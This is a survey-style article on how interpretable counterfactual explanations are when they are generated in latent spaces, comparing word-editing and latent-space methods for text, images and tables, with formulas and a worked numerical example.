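# Interpretability of Counterfactual Explanations Generated in Latent Spaces

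## What a counterfactual explanation is and what a latent space adds

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, close to the original, that a classifier assigns to a different class. It answers the common question of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Researchers use these examples to explain individual decisions by classifiers whose reasoning people cannot inspect directly. Many methods use a second neural network to turn the input into a list of numbers, change those numbers, and turn the result back into a text, an image or a table row. The space of such lists is called a latent space. This second network is about as hard to interpret as the first. In *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2024) describe this as explaining one black box with another, and doubt that the added complexity is worthwhile.

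*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) defines a black box as a predictor whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but uninterpretable by humans. A bank's model can therefore be a black box both to a customer who cannot see it and to an engineer who can read every weight but still not understand how it makes decisions.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year. One counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 and everything else had been the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change before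 the next one, and they argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

According to *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), David Martens and Foster Provost produced the first counterfactual explanations of classifiers. They worked with documents and looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. An explanation can also replace words. If a sentiment classifier calls "This is a good article" positive and "This is a poor article" negative, Delaunay and colleagues describe the adjective as a possible reason for the first classification.

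### The usual objective

Finding a counterfactual is a search problem. Let *x* be the original input, *f* the classifier, *y′* the output the person wants and *x′* a candidate. Wachter and colleagues look for the candidate that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term measures how far the classifier's output for the candidate is from the wanted output, and *d* measures how far the candidate has moved from the original. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. In practice, the search is repeated with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. The search works like ordinary training, except that it adjusts the data point instead of the network's weights. Other authors replace the squared term with a condition. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese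 and Keane (2024) ask for the smallest *d* among all inputs that the classifier puts in the wanted class.

Nearly everything then depends on what counts as close. As a first choice Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by a measure of how much that feature normally varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a feature is the median of the distances between each person's value and the dataset's median for that feature. If the MAD is £8,000 for income and one for the number of open loans, the formula treats an £8,000 raise as equal to paying off one loan. Because the formula adds absolute differences rather than squared ones, it also tends to favour changing only a few features, which makes the result easier to explain.

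Their own trial shows that a poor choice of distance can produce nonsense even with only three features. A small network predicted law students' first-year results from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and the search looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search assigned race values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the variable can only be 0 or 1. After the researchers forced it to be one or the other, one student's grade average went from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4, while their exam scores hardly changed. This happened because the distance treated one grade point the same as one exam point, while the classifier was far more sensitive to grades. When the researchers scaled each feature by its spread, the same two students got grade averages of 3.5 and 2.9, and most of the change was in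 their exam scores.

### Why direct search disappoints on images and text

A photograph has tens of thousands of features, and none of them means anything alone. The same search run over pixels tends to find an adversarial example, an input altered in a way people barely notice that nevertheless changes the classifier's decision. In the standard illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a classifier labels a photograph of a panda a "gibbon" after a change that no viewer would see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a method that takes little computation. It determines for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the classifier's error, then changes all the pixels slightly in that direction. One network attacked this way in the paper misclassified 89.4%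 of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial image "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons why it explains nothing. Work on adversarial examples uses distance measures that favour small changes to many variables, and the resulting images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They concluded that more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactual explanations for images and other high-dimensional, highly structured data.

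Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, find neither reason convincing. Against the first, they point to attacks that alter a single pixel, a change that is visible and as sparse as possible but explains nothing. Against the second, they note that adversarial images still work after someone prints them and photographs the print, so it is odd to call them impossible. They think the difference lies in what the features mean, and that no choice of distance can give the redness of one pixel the kind of meaning that income has for the applicant.

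Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, instead argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples. This seems correct as a definition, and it comes with an explanation of why searching over pixels goes wrong. Training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest point with a different label is therefore very likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. If this explanation is right, restricting the search to realistic inputs should help, even if single pixels remain meaningless.

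In text, by contrast, every change to a sentence is visible, as Alzantot and Sharma (2018) observe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, so the damage shows up as broken language. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives a French example in which an unconstrained search replaces the "why" of "Why do this?" with the word for "building". Restricting the search to synonyms still leaves errors. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that 38% of the changes made by two leading synonym-swapping attacks introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the rules to protect grammar and meaning, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

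McAleese and Keane measured the damage with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a sentence low probability. On short film reviews, HotFlip, a method that swaps in the words that most change the classifier's output, produced sentences with a median perplexity of 653. Counterfactuals written by GPT-4 scored about 277 to 312. On a second dataset, of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, HotFlip again had the highest perplexity of the five methods, but by a smaller margin, at 132 against 69 to 102 for the others. HotFlip and the synonym swappers were designed to attack classifiers, not to explain them. Their results are therefore evidence against word search without a strong check on fluency, but not against every method that edits words.

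### The cure: search where the real data are

The basic objective does not require the result to be plausible. Artelt and Hammer (2019) criticize this in their survey, *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, and describe an added term that keeps the candidate near the real data. Using such a term requires some knowledge of where the real data lie.

The common answer is the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Pixels picked at random almost never form a picture, and real pictures vary in comparatively few ways, such as pose, lighting and shape. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the number of dimensions from how quickly the distance grows from an image to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on. For ImageNet, a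 large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, the estimates were between 26 and 43. As a check, the same method was applied to artificial images of dogs generated from only ten freely varying numbers, and it gave an estimate of around ten.

A generator, the second model that produces the counterfactual, learns such a surface from examples. Its encoder turns an input into a latent vector, and its decoder turns a latent vector back into an input. Similar inputs get nearby vectors, but the single coordinates usually have no stated meaning. If *g* is the decoder and *z* a latent vector, the objective barely changes:

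$$\lambda\,\ell(f(g(z)), y') + d(x, g(z))$$

Here ℓ is any measure of how far the classifier's output is from the wanted one. The search now changes *z* instead of the pixels or words, and the classifier receives only the decoder's output. *Latent-CF* (2020) does this in about the simplest way, starting from the original input's latent code and stepping through the latent space until the wanted class is probable enough. Latent spaces have the same appeal for text. Delaunay and colleagues attribute the move to latent spaces to the unrealistic sentences produced by adding and deleting words.

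Most of these methods use one of four kinds of generator. The first, a variational autoencoder, consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder maps each input to a small cloud of points in the latent space, and the decoder must rebuild the input from any point in that cloud. A penalty pulls all the clouds towards the centre of the space, which leaves fewer empty regions where a search could end up.

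A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One turns random latent vectors into data, and the other learns to distinguish that data from real data. The standard version has no encoder, so finding the latent vector for a given photograph requires another method. The GAN that Pope and colleagues used to generate their dog images produces a 128 by 128 pixel image from 128 latent numbers.

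A diffusion model is trained on data with increasing amounts of random noise added, and learns to remove a little of it at a time. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and removes noise over many steps. The starting noise can serve as the latent vector, and some versions run the whole process in the latent space of an autoencoder.

An invertible network, also known as a normalizing flow, uses only steps that can be reversed exactly. The same network therefore acts as the encoder in one direction and the decoder in the other, and decoding an encoded input recovers the original. In its standard form, it needs as many latent coordinates as the input has features, so it transforms the data without compressing them.

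The assumption behind all this is roughly right for images, with a complication that matters for counterfactuals in particular. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that images lie on several separate surfaces, approximately one per class, and that a single generator cannot represent the gaps between them. A continuous function cannot split a connected space into separate pieces, so a decoder with one connected latent space must fill the region between the 2s and the 8s with something, even if no real image lies there.

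To test this, they gave each class its own generator and kept the total computing budget the same. On handwritten digits, a standard measure of distance from real images fell from 19.1 to 13.5, whereas splitting the data at random raised it to 23.7. On one dataset with a hundred classes, separate generators gave worse results, which they attributed to too few images per class. A counterfactual has to move from one class towards another, so it may well stop in a gap between them.

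The manifold hypothesis is less certain for text. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, examined the vectors that four open language models assign to single tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted each token's neighbours within a growing radius. On a smooth surface this count follows a regular curve, but in all four models many tokens departed from it by more than chance would explain. Latent-space methods for text usually work with codes for whole sentences, which Robinson and colleagues did not test, so their findings are a reason for caution rather than a refutation.

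Searching in a latent space does not rule out adversarial examples either. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, ran four earlier latent-space methods on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. All four changed the classifier's decision for 92 to 98% of the images, but they scored between −0.48 and 0.05 on a measure that is positive when the result lands among real images of the wanted class. A powerful decoder can produce faint adversarial patterns, and a search that aims only for a new label will use them. Zaher and colleagues instead measure distance with vision models trained to withstand adversarial attacks, and their method scores 0.74 with a 95% success rate. They devised the score themselves, in the kind of feature space their method favours, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. Still, it suggests that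 the choice of distance matters even in a latent space.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a counterfactual interpretable may mean any of three things. They may mean that a person can understand the example itself, such as a sentence that makes sense or a picture that shows a cat, or that a person can understand the step that produced it, such as "replace *good* with *poor*". They may also mean that the person learns how the classifier behaves and can, for instance, predict what it would do with the next case. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

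A latent-space method might return a readable sentence, such as "This is a poor article", by adding a vector to the original sentence's latent code, but no one can say what that vector means. Delaunay and colleagues criticize such methods for this. The French sentence with "building" in it has the opposite problem, since the step is clear but the result is gibberish. In the single-pixel attack that Browne and Swift discuss, one can see the picture and point to the altered pixel, and still have no idea what the classifier looks for in a building.

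A readable example can even leave a person with a false belief. Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who receives a counterfactual that is close to her own case, but not the closest, and changes her gender from female to male. Her gender had no effect on the decision, yet she will reasonably take it for a cause. Wachter and colleagues warn against the reverse mistake of treating a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged as evidence that race played no part. Each counterfactual describes only some of what the decision depends on.

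An unreadable step in the latent space does not stop a reader from checking the result. Anyone who doubts the "poor article" example can give the sentence to the classifier and see the decision change, which is a fact about the classifier regardless of how the sentence was produced. But if the generator had returned "That was a poor and tedious book", the decision might also have changed, and the reader could not tell which of the new words caused the change.

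## Choosing where to make the change: readable features or latent coordinates

Anyone who builds or picks a counterfactual method has to decide early whether the search may change human-readable features or latent coordinates. A method that swaps single words would have stopped at "This is a poor article", but one that moves through a latent space doesn't edit individual words and may rewrite the whole sentence.

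Delaunay and colleagues call counterfactual methods for text "transparent" if they edit words and "opaque" if they work in a latent space. They first published this distinction in French, in the 2023 *TAL* journal article *Expliquer une boîte noire sans boîte noire* ("Explaining a black box without a black box").

### Two ways to write down a change

For a direct edit, the text *x* becomes a large table. It has one row for each word in the vocabulary Σ and one column for each of the *d* positions in the text. The cell *x<sub>ij</sub>* contains 1 if word *i* of the vocabulary stands at position *j*, and 0 otherwise. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "This is a good article" fills a table of 50,000 cells, five of which contain a 1. An edit is a second table of the same size, ε, whose cells contain −1 to take a word out, 1 to put a word in, or 0 to leave things alone. Adding the two gives the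 changed text *z*:

$$z_{ij} = \max(0, \min(1, x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}))$$

The maximum and minimum keep every cell at 0 or 1, so removing a word that isn't there has no effect. Replacing "good" with "poor" takes one −1 and one 1, both in the fourth column of ε, and the other 49,998 cells stay at 0. A table with so few nonzero cells is called sparse, and it is easy to read as an instruction. Inserting a word works less well because it shifts every later word by one position, which makes many more cells nonzero.

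The formula for an opaque method is shorter:

$$z = g^{-1}(g(x) + \varepsilon)$$

Here *g* is the encoder, which outputs a vector of *d′* real numbers, and *g*⁻¹ is the decoder. In the objective given earlier, *g* was the decoder and *z* the latent vector, but here *z* is the finished text. The designer picks *d′*. The change ε is also a vector of *d′* real numbers, usually with no zeros and no readable meaning. Despite the notation *g*⁻¹, decoding only roughly undoes encoding unless the network is invertible, so even an ε of zeros may not give back the original sentence. The decoder also has to return some text for every possible vector, including those that no real text produces.

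Neither formula specifies how a method picks ε. The first formula can describe the results of both kinds of method, because we can also write the difference between the original sentence and a latent-space method's output as a table of −1s, 0s and 1s. The methods differ in how they arrive at the result and, in practice, in how many cells of the table are nonzero.

### From deleted words to latent noise

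Delaunay and colleagues treat the two formulas as the ends of a spectrum and divide it into four parts. A method is fully transparent if a person can understand why an edit has its effect. The earliest fully transparent method is SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), which Martens and Provost introduced in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014). They define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the document's class, where removing only some of them would not.

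SEDC first removes the document's words one at a time and records how far each removal moves the classifier's score. It then takes the word whose removal brought the document closest to a change of class and tries removing each remaining word along with it. It keeps extending whichever combination has moved the score most so far, skipping any that contains an explanation it has already found. If the classifier is linear, meaning it adds up one weighted contribution per word, the first explanation found is provably no larger than any other. For other classifiers, a smaller one may exist.

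Martens and Provost tried this on a classifier that keeps advertisements off adult web pages. For one page, SEDC returned six words, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult". Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which would explain why "welcome" was among the six.

Growing Net, one of two methods that Delaunay and colleagues built, is also fully transparent on their scale, but it replaces words instead of deleting them. It looks up each word in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and collects the synonyms, antonyms, and broader and narrower terms one step away, provided they are the same part of speech. Then it makes 2,000 copies of the text and replaces one randomly chosen word in each. If no copy changes the decision, it replaces two words per copy, then three, and so on. It returns the successful copy that is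 closest to the original in WordNet's hierarchy.

Growing Language, their other method, runs the same loop but takes its candidates from words whose vectors in a language model resemble the vector of the word to be replaced. The similarity threshold starts at 0.9 in the published algorithm and 0.8 in the accompanying text, and the method lowers it in steps of 0.02 if no replacement succeeds. It picks the successful text with the fewest changed words. Given "This is one of Polanski's best films", it changed "best" to "worst", whereas SEDC masked the last three words. Delaunay and colleagues call Growing Language partially transparent because a black box supplies the candidates but the edit is still a list of replaced words.

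Polyjuice, by Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), is their example of a partially opaque method. It is the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user enters a sentence and can add one of eight control codes, such as "negation", "insert" or "delete", and mark blanks where the changes should go. The model generates the code or blanks if the user left them out, then fills the blanks. With the code for negation, "It is great for kids" can become "It is not great for children". A filter then drops sentences to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than to the original.

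Fully opaque methods, such as xSPELLS and CounterfactualGAN, encode the text, alter the vector and decode the result. xSPELLS alters the vector with random noise, and CounterfactualGAN uses a generative adversarial network. Neither gives the user a code or any other readable way to understand or control the change.

### Trouble in the middle

The two ends of this spectrum are clear enough, but the border between partially transparent and partially opaque methods is hard to defend. Delaunay and colleagues place MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing) on the transparent side. According to *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), MiCE masks part of the text and uses the language model T5 to fill the gaps, with the desired label as an extra input. Polyjuice works very similarly when the user marks the blanks, except that its extra input is a control code.

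They separate the two because MiCE searches among words, while Polyjuice perturbs the text in a latent space. The French version gives a masked language model and a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, as examples of such a space. But T5, which MiCE uses to make its edits, is also a Transformer. And Polyjuice puts its control code in the text that the model receives, rather than adding an ε to a vector.

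GYC (Generate Your Counterfactuals) shares Polyjuice's place on the spectrum but fits the latent formula much better. *TIGTEC* (2023) describes it as learning changes to the latent vector, under the classifier's control, until the outcome flips. In Polyjuice, Wu and colleagues generate sentences without the classifier and then use it only to select some of them. For this reason, the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions how well Polyjuice's examples reflect the model they are meant to explain.

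A method called CLOSS searches partly in a latent space but still produces a sparse edit. According to McAleese and Keane, its full version adjusts the embedding of the whole input until the classifier's output flips, passes this embedding through a language model to get candidate words, and then replaces words one by one. McAleese and Keane sort methods differently, into adversarial attacks, word substitution and large language models. They too separate MiCE from Polyjuice, but they do so by how much of the work the language model does, which is a more defensible criterion.

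It is more informative to ask what proposes the change and at what point the classifier comes in:

| Method | Source of the change | Role of the classifier | Place on the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | Deletion of the document's own words | Guides every step with its score | Fully transparent |
| Growing Net | WordNet | Tests finished texts | Fully transparent |
| Growing Language | Similarity of word vectors | Tests finished texts | Partially transparent |
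| MiCE | T5, given the wanted label | Guides the search for what to mask | Partially transparent |
| Polyjuice | GPT-2, given a control code | Selects among finished texts | Partially opaque |
| GYC | Learned changes to a latent vector | Guides the generation | Partially opaque |
| xSPELLS | Random noise in a latent space | Tests decoded texts | Fully opaque |

Growing Net and Growing Language get candidate texts from different sources and choose differently among the successful ones, but a reader would have trouble telling which method produced a finished example.

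### Does it matter how the example was found?

Delaunay and colleagues object to explaining one black box with another partly for a practical reason. In their tests, the latent-space methods brought no significant gain to justify the added complexity, although the tests covered only three tasks, all with short texts. Other researchers object on similar grounds. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) argues that a neural generator adds obscurity, and reports that the quality of the explanations depended heavily on the generator. Its alternative, XPROB, edits words according to stated probabilities. In a later paper on XPROB, *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (2024), Cai reports competitive results and more stable explanations than generators gave.

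These last two works concern methods that generate many texts similar to the original and derive an explanation from the whole set. Because the explanation doesn't rest on any single text, the generator's peculiarities can affect it unnoticed. A counterfactual is a claim about one text, and anyone with access to the classifier can test it by running the classifier on that text. Martens and Provost made this point in a 2014 footnote. They were not much concerned about the accuracy of their explanations, because an explanation changes the class by definition and it is easy to make sure that it does. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) remark in passing, among the limitations of *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, that a valid counterfactual should in principle be independent of the method that generated it. Their study used one method on three tables of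 data, and they add that trying other methods would make their findings more general.

An example from Polyjuice shows this reply at its strongest. A classifier was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" mean the same thing. When Polyjuice changed "friend" to "woman" in the second question, the classifier no longer labeled them duplicates. A standard method for scoring the importance of words had given "friend" little weight. Readers can learn something about the classifier from this example without understanding GPT-2, because only one word differs and anyone can reproduce the change in prediction.

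Even a fluent counterfactual from a capable language model still has to be run through the model it explains, to check that it changes the decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), language models made decisions about income data and then wrote counterfactuals for those decisions. When the models could change as much as they liked, 97% of their counterfactuals changed the decision. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, only 36% did.

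Running a counterfactual through the classifier shows that this classifier decides the changed example differently from the original. A refused loan applicant can rarely run this check herself and has to rely on the bank. The check also covers only one version of the classifier. Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025), in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, retrained a classifier of handwritten digits ten times from different starting weights. On a task with two digits, an average of 19.5% of the counterfactuals from REVISE, a latent-space method, stopped working on the retrained classifiers.

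A confirmed flip also doesn't explain why the method returned this example rather than another. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations With Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) discusses a classifier that detects smiles. A counterfactual with a broader smile would tell the reader nothing new, whereas one with a different skin colour would expose a racial bias. Both might pass the check, so what the reader learns depends on which one the method returns. SEDC has a simple rule for choosing, which is to follow the deletions that change the score most. A latent-space method may return the example at the shortest latent distance, but a reader can hardly assess that choice because the distance has no stated meaning.

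Readers may also want to know which changes were needed to change the class. In SEDC, all of them are, because under Martens and Provost's definition putting back any of the deleted words restores the original class. For a rewritten sentence, the reader can undo different combinations of the changes and rerun the classifier. Three independent changes give six partly changed versions to test, which is manageable, but ten give 1,022, many of which will not be grammatical.

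Counterfactuals that edit readable features can also lack support in the training data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if an unbroken path connects it to a correctly classified training example without leaving the region the classifier assigns to that class. Otherwise, it may lie in an isolated region where the training data do not support the classifier's prediction. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of the cases they examined had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. They tested three search methods on the cases most at risk, and in the worst result only 63% of the counterfactuals were justified. All three methods change table features directly, so the problem arises even without a latent space.

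Martens and Provost left open whether an odd explanation is the fault of the search method or the classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) offers some evidence that the classifier can be at fault. It reports that nonsensical counterfactuals for models that analyse computer programs often accompanied wrong predictions, and it suggests using them to find such errors. This works only if the search method can be ruled out as the cause. When SEDC returned "welcome", the oddity had to come from the classifier and its data, because SEDC had only deleted words from a document that the classifier treats as a collection of words. A generator that inserted an odd word would have been a second possible cause. The check seems unable to answer this part of the black-box objection. The same problem affects deletion, to a lesser degree, when the classifier reads whole sentences,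 because a sentence full of gaps is an unusual input.

### Tables, short texts, long texts and images

Table columns already have names, so direct edits are the obvious place to start. A generator can still help by avoiding combinations that do not occur, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of work experience. It also reduces readability less for tables than for other data, because people can compare the decoded row with the original column by column. Direct search carries the risk that Laugel and colleagues describe, and they recommend using the training data where it is available. However, a search steered towards typical data may not find a valid counterfactual. Liedeker and colleagues used a method that moves towards typical members of the wanted class, and it found one for fewer than half of the test cases in each of their three datasets.

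With short texts, it is often possible to try every small deletion. A message of 15 different words has only 575 combinations of up to three words, and Martens and Provost suggest complete search for texts such as search queries and tweets. Replacing words requires a source of candidates that suits the language and subject. WordNet covers general English, and Delaunay and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding counterfactuals for text messages to slang and special characters. They also acknowledge that plausible examples depend on outside knowledge, from a language model or a database, that may not exist for a specialised field. According to *TIGTEC*, Polyjuice has a similar limit because it learns from ready-made pairs of sentences, which many classification tasks lack.

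Complete search is impractical for long texts. A page with 500 different words offers more than 20 million ways to delete three of them, and SEDC's explanations often run to about a dozen words. A fixed list of important words can't replace the search, because on Martens and Provost's web pages the 2,000 words with the largest weights explained fewer than half of the decisions. Guided deletion is a sensible default here, since someone asking about a long document probably doesn't need a fluent rewrite of it. A latent-space method has to decode the whole document again and may make irrelevant changes in any sentence. If the result must read well, a language model can refill only marked passages and leave the rest unchanged, though this can be slow. Delaunay and colleagues left MiCE out of their tests because it required too much computation.

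For images, there is little choice but to make the change in a latent space, because single pixels mean nothing on their own and searching over them directly tends to produce adversarial examples. The designer must still decide how much structure the latent space should have. The method in *OCTET Object Aware Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) encodes street scenes in a space structured to make single objects easier to manipulate. Such structure may need extra labels. Sahatova and colleagues note that one method requires every training image to be divided into labelled regions, and another requires annotated concepts. Access to data can also rule out some methods from the start. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues point out that earlier methods using diffusion models on pixels needed a generator trained on the same data as the classifier, or on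 similar data, and an outside auditor may have neither.

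## Searching a latent space and decoding the result

Most latent-space methods encode the input *x* as a latent vector *z* = *E*(*x*), move to a new point *z′*, decode it as *x′* = *D*(*z′*), and run the classifier *f* on the result. If *f* gives the wanted decision, the search stops and returns *x′*. Otherwise, the method moves to another point, then decodes and classifies again.

The methods differ mainly in how they move through the latent space. Some need the classifier's gradients, while others need only the labels it predicts. Some can use an existing generator, while others must train one for each classifier.

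### A worked example

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) created artificial images, each showing one of two kinds of abstract animal made of eight blocks. The two kinds differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. The researchers made the animal's colour slightly informative about its kind and left the background colour unrelated to it.

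Suppose three numbers describe such an image: leg position *x*₁, colour *x*₂ and background *x*₃. The classifier computes a score, which is positive for one animal and negative for the other:

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1.2$$

The background does not appear in the formula, so it cannot affect the decision. The generator has two latent coordinates, and this is its decoder:

$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = z_2, \qquad x_3 = 0.8\,z_1$$

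It ties the background to the legs, as a generator might after training on pictures in which the two usually vary together.

The search starts at *z* = (1, 1), where the score is 2 + 1 − 1.2 = 1.8. Putting the decoder into the classifier's formula gives 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ − 1.2, so the score rises fastest in the direction *w* = (2, 1). To lower it, the method moves the other way. A step of α = −0.5 along *w* leads to (1, 1) − 0.5 × (2, 1) = (0, 0.5), and decoding that point gives a counterfactual:

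| | Decoded original | Counterfactual | Change | Weight in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Background | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Score | 1.8 | −0.7 | −2.5 | |

The background change had no effect on the score, which would stay at −0.7 if the background were restored to 0.8. But someone comparing the two pictures might well conclude that the background mattered more than the colour, because it visibly changed more.

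This is an example of entanglement, in which one latent coordinate changes several visible features. No search in this latent space can change the legs without also changing the background. To keep the background fixed, the search would have to leave *z*₁ unchanged and lower only the colour, to below −0.8. No such image exists if colours run from 0 to 1.

Entanglement also appears in generators of realistic faces. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, trained a small network to predict how far to shift a GAN's latent vector to change a chosen facial attribute. Other attributes changed along with it. They present this as a strength because the shifts follow the way attributes occur together in real faces, and changing every attribute independently would indeed produce many unrealistic faces. But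 joint changes are a drawback when explaining a classifier, because the pictures do not show which of the changed attributes flipped the decision.

### A step whose effect is known in advance

In the worked example, one can calculate the new score without decoding anything. A step of α along *w* changes the score by α*w*ᵀ*w*, where *w*ᵀ*w* is the sum of the squared entries of *w*. Here the change is −0.5 × (4 + 1) = −2.5.

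Sixt and colleagues obtain the same result for real images by making the classifier part of an invertible network. The network φ turns an image into a latent vector *z* = φ(*x*), and the score is *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*, with *b* a constant. To produce a counterfactual, they add a multiple of *w* and run the network backwards:

$$x' = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x) + \alpha w), \qquad f(x') = f(x) + \alpha\, w^{\top} w$$

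The second equation is exact because encoding *x′* again gives back φ(*x*) + α*w*. Division therefore gives the step size for any desired score. In the worked example, α = −1.8/5 = −0.36 reaches the class boundary, so the step of −0.5 went further than necessary.

The decoder in the example isn't invertible, because it has two coordinates for three features. Adding a third coordinate, with *x*₃ = 0.8*z*₁ + *z*₃, would make it invertible. But the classifier gives *z*₃ no weight, so *w* becomes (2, 1, 0), *z*₃ doesn't change, and the same step still lowers the background by 0.8. The formula predicts the score exactly but doesn't show which visible features will change.

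A trained classifier is also unlikely to ignore a feature as completely as the formula does. When Sixt and colleagues changed only the background of their images, 2.6% of the classifier's decisions flipped, compared with 41.7% for leg position, but the direction of the background's effect was essentially random. In their user study, counterfactuals from this network helped people about as much as a plain grid of images sorted by score.

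Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, use another kind of invertible classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose centre is nearest in the latent space. They average the latent vectors of all training images that the classifier puts in each class, then move along the difference between two averages. To turn an image from class *p* into class *q*, they compute

$$x' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha\,(\bar{\mu}_q - \bar{\mu}_p)\big)$$

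where the two μ̄ are the averages. They give the user two counterfactuals. For one, α puts the image exactly on the boundary between the classes, which shows a minimal change but may produce an ear halfway between a cat's and a dog's. For the other, a rule of thumb takes the image well into the new class. The formula does not guarantee that the classifier will then choose class *q*, although Hvilshøj and colleagues observed that it did in practice.

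Features such as background and orientation are expected to cancel out in the averages, which is plausible if they are unrelated to the class. But if one class tends to appear against a darker background, the difference between the averages will include that too.

The averaging is done only once, and each counterfactual then takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. One competing method that Hvilshøj and colleagues mention may query the classifier a thousand times by default. However, the averaging method requires the classifier itself to be an invertible network, so it cannot explain an ordinary model that a bank already uses.

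In *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space*, Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) apply a similar straight-line move to other two-class models. They train an autoencoder on the classifier's predictions so that each class forms a cluster, and move *z* to (1 − α)*z* + αμ, where μ is the centre of the target class. The effect of a step is no longer known in advance, so they try several values of α and query the classifier each time. A second latent code, which the search does not change, is meant to hold information unrelated to the label.

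### Following the classifier's gradient

For most combinations of classifier and generator, there is no formula for the whole step, but one can still calculate which small step would help most. *Latent-CF* starts at *z* = *E*(*x*) and repeats

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\, \nabla_z\, \mathcal{L}\big(p, f(D(z))\big)$$

Here *f* gives a probability, *p* is the target probability (0.5 for the boundary), 𝓛 measures how far the classifier's output is from *p*, and η sets the step size. The gradient ∇ measures how the loss changes with each latent coordinate. Computing it requires backpropagation through the classifier and then the decoder. The search stops once the loss is within a set tolerance.

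In the worked example, the gradient always lies along *w*, so Latent-CF would take many small steps along the same line and stop near (0.28, 0.64), where the score is zero. In a real network, the best direction changes from point to point, and the method has to recalculate it after every step.

The formula does not penalize distance from the original, so the result stays nearby only because the search starts there and stops as soon as it finds a counterfactual. The method requires a differentiable classifier and an autoencoder trained on the same data. The autoencoder is trained without the classifier, so it can be reused with other classifiers of the same data.

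Latent-CF changed 29.7% of the pixels on average when turning fours into nines and nines into fours, while plain gradient descent on the pixels changed 96.9%. Prototype, which also searches over pixels but adds several penalties, changed 15.5% but took 7.3 seconds per image, compared with 1.4 for Latent-CF.

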